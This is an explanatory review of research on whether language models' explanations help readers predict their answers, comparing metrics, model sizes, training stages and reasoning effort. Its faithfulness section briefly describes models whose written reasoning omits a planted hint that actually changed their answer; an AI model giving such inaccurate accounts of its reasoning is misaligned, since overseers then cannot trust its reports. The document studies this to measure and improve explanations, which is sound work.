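# How well language models' explanations predict their behavior, by model size, training and task

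## What it means to predict a model from its explanation

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question and give reasons for its answer. One way to judge such an explanation is by whether it helps a reader predict how the same model will answer related questions. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will then expect it to answer that penguins can fly. If it does, the explanation was a good guide to the model, even though the answer about penguins is wrong. If the model instead answers, correctly, that penguins cannot fly, its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used this example in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* to introduce counterfactual simulatability, an older idea that they were the first to measure for explanations in free-form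 text.

Their main example comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich) in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes. It explained that Casablanca is in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. The facts are correct and the reasoning is coherent. Anyone who had read this explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer yes again when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but it answered no.

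A model can also follow a poor rule and describe it accurately. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". That policy would be foolish, but if the statement were accurate, an auditor could use it to predict the model's refusals and see where the model would refuse harmless requests and let harmful ones through. Simulatability is a property of the explanation, so a model can score well on it while behaving badly.

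### The test, step by step

A test of counterfactual simulatability has six parts, which the Casablanca case fills in as follows.

1. The original question. Researchers ask the explained model, meaning the model whose explanations they are testing, whether a BLT is hard to find in Casablanca.
2. The answer. The model answers yes.
3. The explanation. The model gives its reasons, either before the answer or after it.
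4. The counterfactual. Researchers pick a related question, here the one about pork belly. The word means only a changed version of the original input.
5. The prediction. A simulator, which may be a person or another language model, reads the first three items and predicts the explained model's answer to the counterfactual. The simulator's job is to say what the model will answer, whatever the right answer may be.
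6. The comparison. Researchers put the counterfactual to the explained model and check its answer against the prediction.

An older form of the test, forward simulation, leaves out the fourth step. As *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes it, the simulator predicts the model's output from an input and the explanation of that same input. But an explanation often reveals the answer it explains. GPT-4's explanation about the BLT concludes that the sandwich might be hard to find, so a simulator could "predict" the answer by reading the last line. Using a new question prevents this and makes the test harder, because the explanation has to apply to a case it does not mention.

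Much depends on where the counterfactuals come from. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read each explanation and write follow-up questions whose answers a reader could confidently guess. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) took its counterfactuals from existing data instead. A typical question describes a patient and asks whether the patient has heart disease, and the counterfactual is another record from the same data set that differs in at most two features, such as age or type of chest pain. Using real records avoids absurd combinations of features, but the records are chosen without regard to the explanation, so the answers to some may depend on a feature that the explanation never mentioned.

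The choice of simulator also matters. Most recent work uses language models because human readers are slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues tested this substitution by measuring agreement between simulators with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. On factual questions, kappa was 0.504 between pairs of humans and 0.486 between GPT-4 and humans. On a second task, in which the explained model picks the better of two replies to a post, the values were 0.265 and 0.296. GPT-4 was therefore about as good a substitute for a human simulator as another human. The low agreement among humans shows that people who read the same explanation often draw different predictions from it.

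### When an explanation supports no prediction

An explanation doesn't cover every related question, so Chen and colleagues let the simulator decline to guess. It should guess only if the original question, the answer and the explanation together logically imply an answer to the new question. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, it should also say that pigs can, since pigs are omnivores, but if it explains only that omnivores can eat meat, that implies no answer about pigs and chopsticks. Similarly, if a model reasons that Marco Rubio has no close relationship with Allah because he is a Christian, that doesn't imply what it will say about Barack Obama's religion. An explanation can also be too narrow to apply to other questions. If a model justifies growing citrus in Ulaanbaatar by asserting that citrus trees can grow there, a reader can't use that to predict its answer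 about palm trees.

The simulator has to follow the explanation even where it is false. In one worked example, a model explains that an elephant weighs about one pound and so could not easily defeat a macaque. The simulator should then predict that the model will also deny that an elephant can defeat a tiger. For anything the explanation doesn't cover, the simulator uses its own general knowledge, such as the fact that pigs are omnivores.

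People can disagree about whether an explanation lets them predict a model's answer to a new question. For example, a model argued that a monkey would not outlive a human, because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some of the human simulators thought they could then predict its answer on whether turtles outlive sharks, since the explanation shows a method, which is to compare lifespans. Others thought they could not, since it doesn't give the lifespan of either turtles or sharks.

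A deeper problem with letting simulators use their own knowledge is that the explained model may not share it. A model that wrongly classed pigs as non-omnivores could answer that pigs don't use chopsticks and still be consistent with its explanation, but the test would count this as a failure. Chen and colleagues accept this limitation because probing what a model believes for every counterfactual would take too long. Mayne and colleagues think it distorts the results. They cite an explanation that a bee hummingbird (2 grams) cannot balance a pea (1 gram) on a scale, followed by the question of whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the simulator must know how much the model believes a dollar bill weighs, which the explanation doesn't reveal. Their objection seems right for this example, and it is a good reason to keep counterfactuals close to the original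 question. It is weaker for the pork belly question, where the only extra fact needed is that pork belly is pork.

Tasks with free-form answers raise a different problem, because nobody can predict an answer's exact wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that summarizes news and explains that a summary should include the key event. Given an article on the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics, a reader can infer that the summary will mention the ceremony. The comparison in the sixth step therefore has to check for some feature of the answer, since two whole answers will almost never match. For this reason, most of the evidence comes from questions with two possible answers.

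### Plausibility and faithfulness

Two other standards for explanations are widely used, and people often mistake results on one standard for results on another. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They warn that confusing the two can do harm. For example, a judge might find a model's reasons for forecasting that a defendant will reoffend persuasive, and wrongly assume that those reasons produced the forecast. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, use much the same definitions for today's models and add that people often find a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong.

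The BLT explanation shows that plausibility does not guarantee simulatability. Human readers would rate it well for factual correctness and coherence, which is how Chen and colleagues measured plausibility, but it led to a false prediction. Across their explanations, they found almost no correlation between plausibility and predictive value.

Faithfulness is harder to separate from simulatability, and researchers disagree about how far to try. Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a human makes the prediction from the explanation. They illustrate the difference with a printout of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The printout is a perfectly faithful explanation, because anyone who ran the model with those weights would reproduce its answers, but no human could predict the answers by reading it.

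An explanation can also fail a faithfulness test and still support good predictions. In a common test, researchers insert a hint into the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A and its written reasoning never mentions the professor, they count the reasoning as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, observe that the same reasoning may still contain enough detail for an observer to work out the model's answer. In their view, an omitted hint may show only that the explanation is incomplete. Even if they are wrong about that, the same text can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

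Mayne and colleagues go further than Chen and colleagues by defining a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model on related inputs. This requirement is reasonable but weaker than Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to trust answers with highlighted content words, even though the highlights do not reflect how the system reaches its answers. This example concerns users' success at their own task, so it does not carry over exactly to simulatability. But Mayne and colleagues found something similar when they replaced a model's explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer, and simulators kept most of the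 benefit. It therefore seems best to treat a gain in prediction as evidence that the explanation contains usable information about the model's behavior, and to treat whether it describes the model's actual reasoning as a separate question.

### Simulation precision

Chen and colleagues' main measure uses only the counterfactuals on which the simulator was willing to predict:

simulation precision = (predictable counterfactuals on which the prediction matches the model's answer) ÷ (all predictable counterfactuals)

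Three follow-ups to the BLT question could ask about pork belly, pepperoni pizza and whether a café is easy to find. The explanation implies nothing about cafés, so the third question is not counted. If GPT-4's answer contradicted the prediction for pork belly but matched it for pepperoni pizza, the explanation's precision would be one half. Simulation generality measures how varied the predictable counterfactuals are, calculated as one minus their average similarity to one another.

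On yes-or-no questions, random guessing would match half the time, so a precision of 80% is less impressive than it sounds. To check the method, Chen and colleagues took factual questions that the model had answered correctly and made it justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, which shows that the measure reacts to bad explanations. They also had people explain their own answers and then answer the follow-up questions themselves. The human explanations reached only 91.5%, against 82.8% for GPT-4's on the same examples, so 100% would be an unreasonable standard for a model.

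Precision doesn't measure how well the simulator would have done without the explanation. This matters because a simulator that is itself a language model can score well by simply answering the question, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found. The remedy is to test simulators both before and after they see the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses this two-phase design and contrasts it with Chen and colleagues' single round, in which simulators always have the explanation.

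### Simulatability gain and its normalized form

Mayne and colleagues also test twice. In both conditions the simulator sees the original question, the explained model's answer to it, and the counterfactual. In one of them it sees the explanation as well. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A gain of 5 points means different things at different starting levels. From 50% accuracy it removes a tenth of the errors, and from 90% it removes half of them. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible, and call the result the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

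NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

An NSG of 1 means that the simulator predicts every answer correctly once it has the explanation. An NSG of 0 means that the explanation makes no difference to accuracy, and a negative NSG means that the simulator does worse with the explanation than without it. The score cannot exceed 1, but it can fall far below 0. For example, if accuracy fell from 90% without the explanation to 70% with it, the NSG would be −2. The score is also unstable when accuracy without the explanation is high, because the gain is then divided by a small number.

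Three of the 18 models in Mayne and colleagues' study show how the choice of measure can change a conclusion. Alibaba's Qwen 3 0.6B is very small, with 0.6 billion parameters (weights). Google's Gemma 3 4B has about 4 billion. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025 without disclosing its size, is far more capable. The figures are averages over five language models used as simulators, on counterfactuals from seven data sets.

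| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | Largest possible gain (points) | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.73% | 69.51% | 3.78 | 34.27 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.37% | 81.19% | 10.82 | 29.63 | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.00% | 81.38% | 7.38 | 26.00 | 28.4% |

For Qwen 3 0.6B, the simulators' accuracy rose from 65.73% without the explanation to 69.51% with it, a gain of 3.78 points. Without the explanation they were 34.27 points short of perfect accuracy, so the gain closed 11.0% of that gap (3.78 ÷ 34.27). The same calculation gives 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B (10.82 ÷ 29.63) and 28.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 (7.38 ÷ 26.00).

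Qwen comes last on every measure, but the order of the other two depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.5 leads by only 0.19 points in accuracy with the explanation. Gemma 3 4B leads by about 8 points in NSG, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two NSG scores do not overlap. Per 10,000 predictions about each model, simulators without explanations get 2,963 wrong for Gemma and 2,600 wrong for Claude. With explanations, they get 1,881 and 1,862 wrong. Claude was easier to predict without explanations, so its explanations had fewer errors to correct, and they also corrected a smaller share of them.

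The subtraction alone produces this swap, since Gemma already leads on the plain gain. Dividing by the room for improvement narrows its lead a little. Accuracy with the explanation measures how well someone can predict a model using all the available information, while the gain and the NSG measure how much the explanation itself contributed.

A model that does not always give the same answer to the same question cannot reach an NSG of 100%. Mayne and colleagues sampled repeated answers from Qwen 3 32B and calculated that even a simulator who always knew its most likely answer would reach only 77.8%. The measured score was 35.6%, so inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall. The scores also depend on who is predicting. The two strongest simulators in the study gained about 5 points from explanations and the other three gained between 11 and 12, largely because the strong ones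 had been right more often before seeing the explanations. Individual failures don't show up in averages, so Mayne and colleagues separately count highly misleading explanations, after which all five simulators predict the model's answer wrongly.

One also cannot directly compare a precision from Chen and colleagues with an accuracy from Mayne and colleagues. The precision covers only questions that were written to fit the explanation and on which the explanation gives some guidance, whereas the accuracy covers every counterfactual, including those on which the simulator can do little more than guess.

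### What the comparisons vary

With these measures, researchers have compared explanations along several lines. One is model size, usually the number of parameters. Larger models tend to answer more questions correctly, and it would be natural to expect them to explain themselves better too. The Gemma and Claude figures already suggest that this does not follow automatically. (Claude's size is not public, but nobody doubts that it is the more capable of the two.)

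Another is training. Developers first train a base model to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text. It can continue a document, but it has had no dedicated training to act as an assistant. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trains it on examples of instructions and good responses. Preference training pushes it further towards responses that people, or other models acting as judges, prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to score responses as people would and the main model learns to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains them on tasks such as mathematics and code where a program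 can check the answer. Researchers often call a model "aligned" if it has been through instruction tuning and preference training. None of these stages necessarily rewards explanations for predicting what the model will do elsewhere, and preference training could in principle reward explanations that merely sound good. Researchers can measure the effect of each stage in Olmo 3, a family of openly released models, because its developers published a copy of the model from every stage.

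Explanations also differ in whether the model writes them before or after its answer. In a chain-of-thought explanation, the model writes its reasoning first, then gives an answer that depends on both the question and that reasoning. In a post-hoc explanation, it answers first and then writes a justification. Chen and colleagues expected chain-of-thought explanations to predict behavior better, because reasoning written before the answer can influence it, while a justification written afterwards cannot.

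Finally, the studies use different kinds of tasks. The explained models answer multi-step factual questions, choose between two replies, classify patients or employees from short descriptions, decide who should die in a traffic accident, and write summaries. In some of these tasks, a short explanation can state most of what decides the answer, such as a single fact about pork. In others, many weak considerations may affect the answer, and any explanation of readable length has to leave some out.

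## Model size, capability and reasoning effort

The word "scale" can refer to a model's number of parameters, its general capability, or the amount of computation it spends on reasoning before it answers. These often increase together, but not always. Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 each include a model with about 4 billion parameters, but in the test by Mayne and colleagues, the Gemma model's explanations closed 36.5% of the gap to perfect prediction and the Qwen model's closed 24.2%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameter counts of their main commercial models secret, so comparisons among those models go from each developer's cheapest model to its most capable. Users can often tell the same model to reason briefly or at length, which changes its reasoning effort but not its size.

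### Early comparisons

Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4's explanations had higher simulation precision than those of the older GPT-3.5. The difference was 5.5 points (roughly 82.5% against 77%) on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several factual steps to answer, and 6.5 points (roughly 92% against 86%) on questions that ask which of two replies people preferred. They cautioned in a footnote that this does not show that size caused the difference, since the two models may differ in many other ways.

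GPT-4's higher precision score could also have come from its answers being easier to guess. On the preference questions, GPT-4 was also the simulator, so it predicted its own answers in one half of the comparison and another model's in the other. That concern does not apply to StrategyQA, where people made the predictions.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) reported a less encouraging result for two small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Its benchmark tested how well GPT-4, acting as a simulator, could predict each model's answers to yes-or-no questions on twelve topics, including hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and power-seeking. GPT-4 read ten similar questions with the model's answers, then estimated the probability that the model would answer yes to a new one. In a second condition, it also read the model's explanation of each of the ten answers. Each question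 came from a template with five blanks, and the test questions filled some of the blanks with phrases that the simulator had not seen before.

Mills and colleagues scored the estimates by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect estimate and grows as the estimate gets worse. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average was 0.10 with or without explanations. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.08 without explanations and 0.10 with them. Nearly all of that increase came from one topic, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), where the error rose from 0.12 to 0.27. Three other kinds of explanation, such as lists of the words the model had attended to most, did not reliably help either.

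A poor simulator could have produced the same result, so Mills and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a simple formula in place of the explained model. A rough description of the formula cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. GPT-4 could evidently use a good explanation. Human simulators, who worked on a sample of the questions, also did not clearly benefit from the models' explanations overall.

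The test was hard, so this result does not establish that models of this size cannot explain themselves usefully. The simulator was already given ten answers to learn from, while Chen and colleagues' simulators were given one, and the explanations it was given were all about other questions. The two models were also weak for their size by later standards.

### Eighteen models on the same questions

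Mayne and colleagues provide much more detailed evidence on model size. They took 1,000 pairs of a question and a counterfactual from each of seven data sets. Six contain records about people, and the explained model has to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee will leave, whether someone earns more than $50,000, or whether a bank's customer will accept an offer. The seventh contains dilemmas for a self-driving car. They grouped numbers such as age into bands and turned each record into a short description. They also made sure that the records close to any given one had a mix of real outcomes.

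Each of the 18 explained models answered every question once, sometimes writing the explanation before the answer and sometimes after it. The five simulators were gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3 27B from Google, and Qwen 3 32B from Alibaba. The table gives the averages over all five. Its last column shows how often an explanation was highly misleading, which Mayne and colleagues published for ten of the models.

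| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | 95% interval for NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 9.1–13.0 | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 66.2% | 71.5% | 15.8% | 13.6–17.8 | – |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.3% | 76.7% | 24.2% | 21.8–26.3 | – |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 29.2% | 26.7–31.5 | – |
| Qwen 3 14B | 72.9% | 82.1% | 33.9% | 31.6–36.1 | – |
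| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 33.5–37.7 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 15.4–19.5 | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 34.3–39.0 | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.6% | 81.2% | 33.7% | 31.1–36.4 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 32.6–37.4 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 30.5–35.3 | 8.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.4% | 81.8% | 34.3% | 32.0–36.8 | – |
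| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 32.3–37.2 | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 24.3–29.5 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% | 31.2–36.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 25.6–30.8 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 28.1–33.5 | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 26.1–30.7 | 7.8% |

In the Qwen 3 family, the NSG rises with model size at every step, from 11.0% for the smallest model to 35.6% for the largest. The differences between successive sizes shrink as the models get larger, and the intervals for the 14B and 32B models overlap. Simulators given explanations predicted the 14B model slightly better than the 32B model, but the 32B model has the higher NSG because its answers were harder to predict without an explanation.

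In Gemma 3, by contrast, NSG doubles between the 1B and 4B models and then stays flat, even in a model with almost seven times as many parameters as the 4B. In the GPT-5 family, scores rise slightly with capability, but by less than the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the middle model of its family, scores clearly higher than the more capable Claude Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3 Flash scores slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro. None of the eight commercial models has a higher NSG than Gemma 3 4B, which can run on a laptop.

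Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves badly, but that past a modest level of capability, the quality of explanations is no longer linked to model size. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that Hase and Potts (2026) also found that larger models don't necessarily explain themselves better than medium ones.

The smallest models score lower than the others by far more than any margin of error, but the order of the others deserves little weight. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the question prompt for Qwen 3 32B on three of the data sets, its NSG varied from 26.3% to 29.9%, a wider range than that across the three larger Gemma models. The NSG also depends on the simulator's errors. Without an explanation, the simulator gpt-oss-20b predicted a change of answer in 35.4% of the cases in which the explained model's answer had stayed the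 same; with one, it did so in 18.2%. For Gemini 3 Flash, another simulator, the figures were 17.2% and 11.8%. Part of the NSG therefore comes from explanations correcting a simulator's tendency to predict that small changes in a record will change the answer when they don't.

A simulator may also benefit more from explanations written by models in its own family. Gemma explanations seemed to help Gemma 3 27B more than they helped the other simulators. In a separate analysis, Mayne and colleagues left out simulators from the explained model's own family and kept only questions on which some outside model had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models then averaged 35.9% and the three larger Gemma models 35.0%, whereas in the main results the Gemma models were ahead, 35.1% to 33.9%.

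In that analysis, Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model has any advantage in explaining itself. In every family, the models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG higher than explanations swapped in from other families, even when the outside model was stronger. If general skill at writing explanations were what mattered, the stronger model's explanations should have scored higher.

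One of their cases shows how this can happen. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a poorly paid saleswoman in an entry-level job would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation put most weight on her short time there, while Sonnet's emphasized that her pay and position were low for someone of her age and education. In the counterfactual, she had a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted both answers correctly from each model's own explanation, and all five got both wrong when the explanations were swapped. Neither explanation is a better account of why employees leave, and a more knowledgeable author could not have improved either one without knowing which model it was about.

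### Explanations that mislead every simulator

The smallest models give highly misleading explanations about twice as often as the rest. The rate is 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B and 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B, compared with 5.8% to 8.8% for the eight other models for which Mayne and colleagues report a figure. Among those eight, more capable models don't reliably have lower rates. Claude Opus 4.5 has a lower rate than Claude Haiku 4.5, but Gemini 3 Pro has a higher rate than Gemini 3 Flash.

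The name is a little stronger than the measurement, which doesn't require that any of the five simulators would have predicted correctly without the explanation. It may therefore count some questions on which all five would have been wrong anyway.

In other cases, the explanation left out something that mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as an executive manager earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Its explanation gave her occupation as the dominant factor and discussed her sex, age and education, but did not mention her race or marital status. When the description was changed to a Black, divorced woman in the same job, Sonnet predicted that she earned less, which a reader of the explanation had no reason to expect. This example should not be taken as typical, because across the income questions, highly misleading explanations became more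 common when a person's education or occupation was changed, but not when their race, sex or age was.

More capable models' stated confidence is a better guide to when their explanations will be useful. Mayne and colleagues asked each model to state its confidence as high, medium or low. For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised the simulators' accuracy by 16.8 points when the model's stated confidence was high and by 8.9 points when it was medium. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gains were 13.3 and 4.7 points. All eight commercial models had larger gains at high confidence than at medium, but results for the open models were mixed. For Qwen 3 32B, the two gains were almost equal (13.5 and 13.8 points).

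### What the simulator knows beforehand

The advantage of larger models depends on what the simulator knows before it reads the explanation. In a variant of their main test, Mayne and colleagues used a baseline in which the simulator sees only the counterfactual, so the gain includes everything it learns from the original question, the answer and the explanation. They tested the six Qwen 3 models this way with three of the simulators. All six gains were positive, but the largest was for Qwen 3 0.6B, which comes last in the main test.

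Qwen 3 0.6B gives nearly the same answer to every question in a data set. A simulator without information about the model will predict as if the model weighs the evidence, and will often be wrong. Giving the simulator one of the model's answers corrects much of this error. The written explanation can probably add little, because it discusses the details of one patient or employee, and those details hardly affect the model's answers.

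The main version of the test is the better guide for judging explanations, because it measures how much they help someone who can already see the model's answers. In that version, the smallest model's explanations help the least. The other version measures how much one answer and its explanation together reveal to someone who has not seen the model before. This is also reasonable to measure, and on these data the smallest model's answer and explanation reveal the most.

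### More reasoning before the answer

More reasoning has at most a small effect on how well a model's explanations predict its behavior. Mayne and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with no, low, medium and high reasoning. Sonnet's explanations were slightly more useful with high reasoning than with none, and the difference was statistically reliable. For GPT-5.2, the differences were within the margin of error.

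The experiment that swapped explanations between Sonnet and GPT-5.2 gives some idea of the size of the effect. With each model's own explanations, NSG rose from 33.9% without reasoning to 39.8% at the high setting for Sonnet, and from 31.6% to 36.4% for GPT-5.2. Most of the rise in both models came between the first setting and the second, when reasoning was switched on. The comparison is rough because these figures cover only questions on which the two models agreed, and that set can differ between settings.

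Mayne and colleagues also checked whether a model's explanations were more useful on questions it had reasoned about for longer. They scored each explanation +1 if it turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it changed nothing. The correlation between this score and the length of the reasoning was slightly negative for all eight commercial models, ranging from −0.018 to −0.061. Hard questions may call for more reasoning and also produce answers that are harder to predict, so this result does not show that longer reasoning makes explanations less useful.

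The choice of questions limits what we can conclude about reasoning effort. Extra reasoning hardly changed the models' accuracy on these records. GPT-5.2 was right 66.5% of the time with no reasoning and 67.0% at the high setting, while Sonnet's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 55.0%. If a short patient description gives a model little to work out, longer reasoning also has little to add to the explanation. The effect on explanations could be larger for problems that take many steps to solve.

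### Does the explanation mention what changed the answer?

A faithfulness test that uses no simulator shows a clearer trend with size. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) insert one word into a question, see whether the model's answer changes, and check whether its explanation of the new answer mentions the word.

In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B is given a text in which a teacher tells her students to be quiet in a museum. It has to say whether the text supports the statement that she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip, contradicts it, or does neither. It answers "neither". When the researchers change "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", it switches to "contradicts" and explains that being told to be quiet doesn't fit with exultant enjoyment. The explanation mentions the inserted word, so it passes. In another example, the text describes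 a man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the statement is that the man is outdoors. The model first answers "neither". When the researchers change "building" to "greyish building", it switches to "supports" and explains that people sweep the ground outdoors. This explanation fails because it doesn't mention "greyish", the word that changed the answer.

Counting passes is not enough, because a model could pass every time by repeating the whole question in its explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore use two rates:

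- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of answer-changing words that the explanation mentions.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of words that did not change the answer but that the explanation mentions anyway.

A model that repeats the whole question scores 100% on both. A good explanation has a high TPR and a low FPR.

The phi-CCT (short for phi correlational counterfactual test) combines the two into one number. It is the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. It equals 1 if the explanations mention exactly the words that mattered, and 0 if mentions have nothing to do with what mattered. If k is the number of answer-changing insertions divided by the number of other insertions, then:

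phi-CCT = √k × (TPR − FPR) ÷ √[(k × TPR + FPR) × (k × (1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR)]

The phi-CCT depends on k, which is a weakness. For a model with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 20%, if half of the inserted words change its answers, k is 1 and the phi-CCT is 0.41. If only 1.4% of them do, as with Qwen 2.5 72B on one data set, the phi-CCT drops to 0.12, although the model is just as selective about what it mentions. So if inserted words change larger models' answers less often, that alone will lower their phi-CCT, even if their explanations are no worse.

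Siegel and colleagues' other measure, the F-AUROC, avoids this. They ask the model for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot the TPR against the FPR for each. The F-AUROC is the area under the outer edge of these points. It runs from 0.5, for a model whose mentions carry no information about what changed its answers, to 1, for a model that mentions all the words that changed its answers and no others. If all five levels gave the rates in the example above, the area would be 0.7, however rare the answer-changing words were. Brevity alone also doesn't raise the F-AUROC, whereas short explanations tend to raise the phi-CCT when few words change the answer.

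The researchers tested 75 models from 13 families, 41 of them instruction-tuned and 34 of them base models. The smallest had half a billion parameters. They used questions from three data sets about common sense and simple inference, with 20,000 insertions in each. Because most random insertions produce odd sentences, they kept only the 5% that a language model rated as most natural.

Within each family of tuned models, larger models had higher F-AUROC. All the measures also rose with accuracy on the original questions, F-AUROC most consistently. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models mentioned more of the words that mattered without mentioning more of those that didn't.

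This differs from helping a simulator predict the model's answers. Siegel and colleagues look at the explanation the model gives for its new answer, after it has seen the changed question. In a simulation test, the explanation comes before the change and has to help a reader predict an answer the model has yet to give. An explanation that mentions "exultantly" passes Siegel and colleagues' test even if it doesn't make clear which way the word pushed the answer. In a simulation test, an explanation that states a general rule can help a reader predict answers in cases whose details it never mentions.

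The word-insertion test also has limits. It covers only adjectives and adverbs, and an explanation must contain the inserted word or another form of it to count as mentioning it, so a synonym counts as an omission. A remark that the word is irrelevant counts as a mention. Siegel and colleagues point out that on common-sense questions, an accurate model's real reasons are probably the ones people would find acceptable. A larger model could therefore score better by giving the reasons a sensible person would give, without being any better at describing itself.

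### Why the studies disagree

Two other research groups did not find that larger models explain themselves more faithfully. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, compared eleven open models on five tasks. They used several older tests and their own measure, CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the question contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then checks whether the two patterns match. With only eleven models, they could neither detect a relation between model size and faithfulness nor rule one out.

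Matton and colleagues' *Walk the Talk?* (2025) is the more direct challenge, since Mayne and colleagues cite it as finding that faithfulness declines with model size. Matton and colleagues have a language model list the concepts in a question and then change them one at a time. When Mayne and colleagues applied this method to the medical records in their own study, it produced impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. These cases are a reason not to use the method on such records, but they don't show that the original results were wrong.

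The capability threshold that Mayne and colleagues propose fits the simulation results well, but it does not account for the difference between the two studies. Siegel and colleagues tested many small models, and a steep rise among those would produce an upward trend overall even if larger models showed no further improvement. However, they also found larger models ahead within every family, including families with tuned models of 70 billion parameters or more, which a threshold does not explain. The threshold also cannot be a fixed number of parameters, because Gemma 3 levels off at 4 billion and Qwen 3 is still improving at 14 billion. The plateau may not continue in newer models, since Mayne and colleagues ran their experiments in January 2026 and developers have released stronger models since.

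The tasks could also be responsible. A common-sense question often turns on one or two words, and a capable model can name them. A patient's record contains up to 13 features that may each matter a little, and the more subtly a model weighs them, the harder its judgment may be to explain in a paragraph. If so, greater capability would improve explanations of simple decisions but do little for explanations of complicated ones. This is plausible, but it can't be checked against these results because neither group used the other's questions.

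The evidence is stronger that the choice of measure matters. Qwen 3 0.6B went from last to first in its family when Mayne and colleagues changed what the simulator knew beforehand and used three simulators instead of five, while keeping the explained models and the questions the same. The measures in the word-insertion study and the simulation study differ by more than that, since the first is whether an explanation mentions an inserted word and the second is whether it helps a reader predict a new answer. Noah Siegel is an author of both studies, so this is not a dispute between rival research groups.

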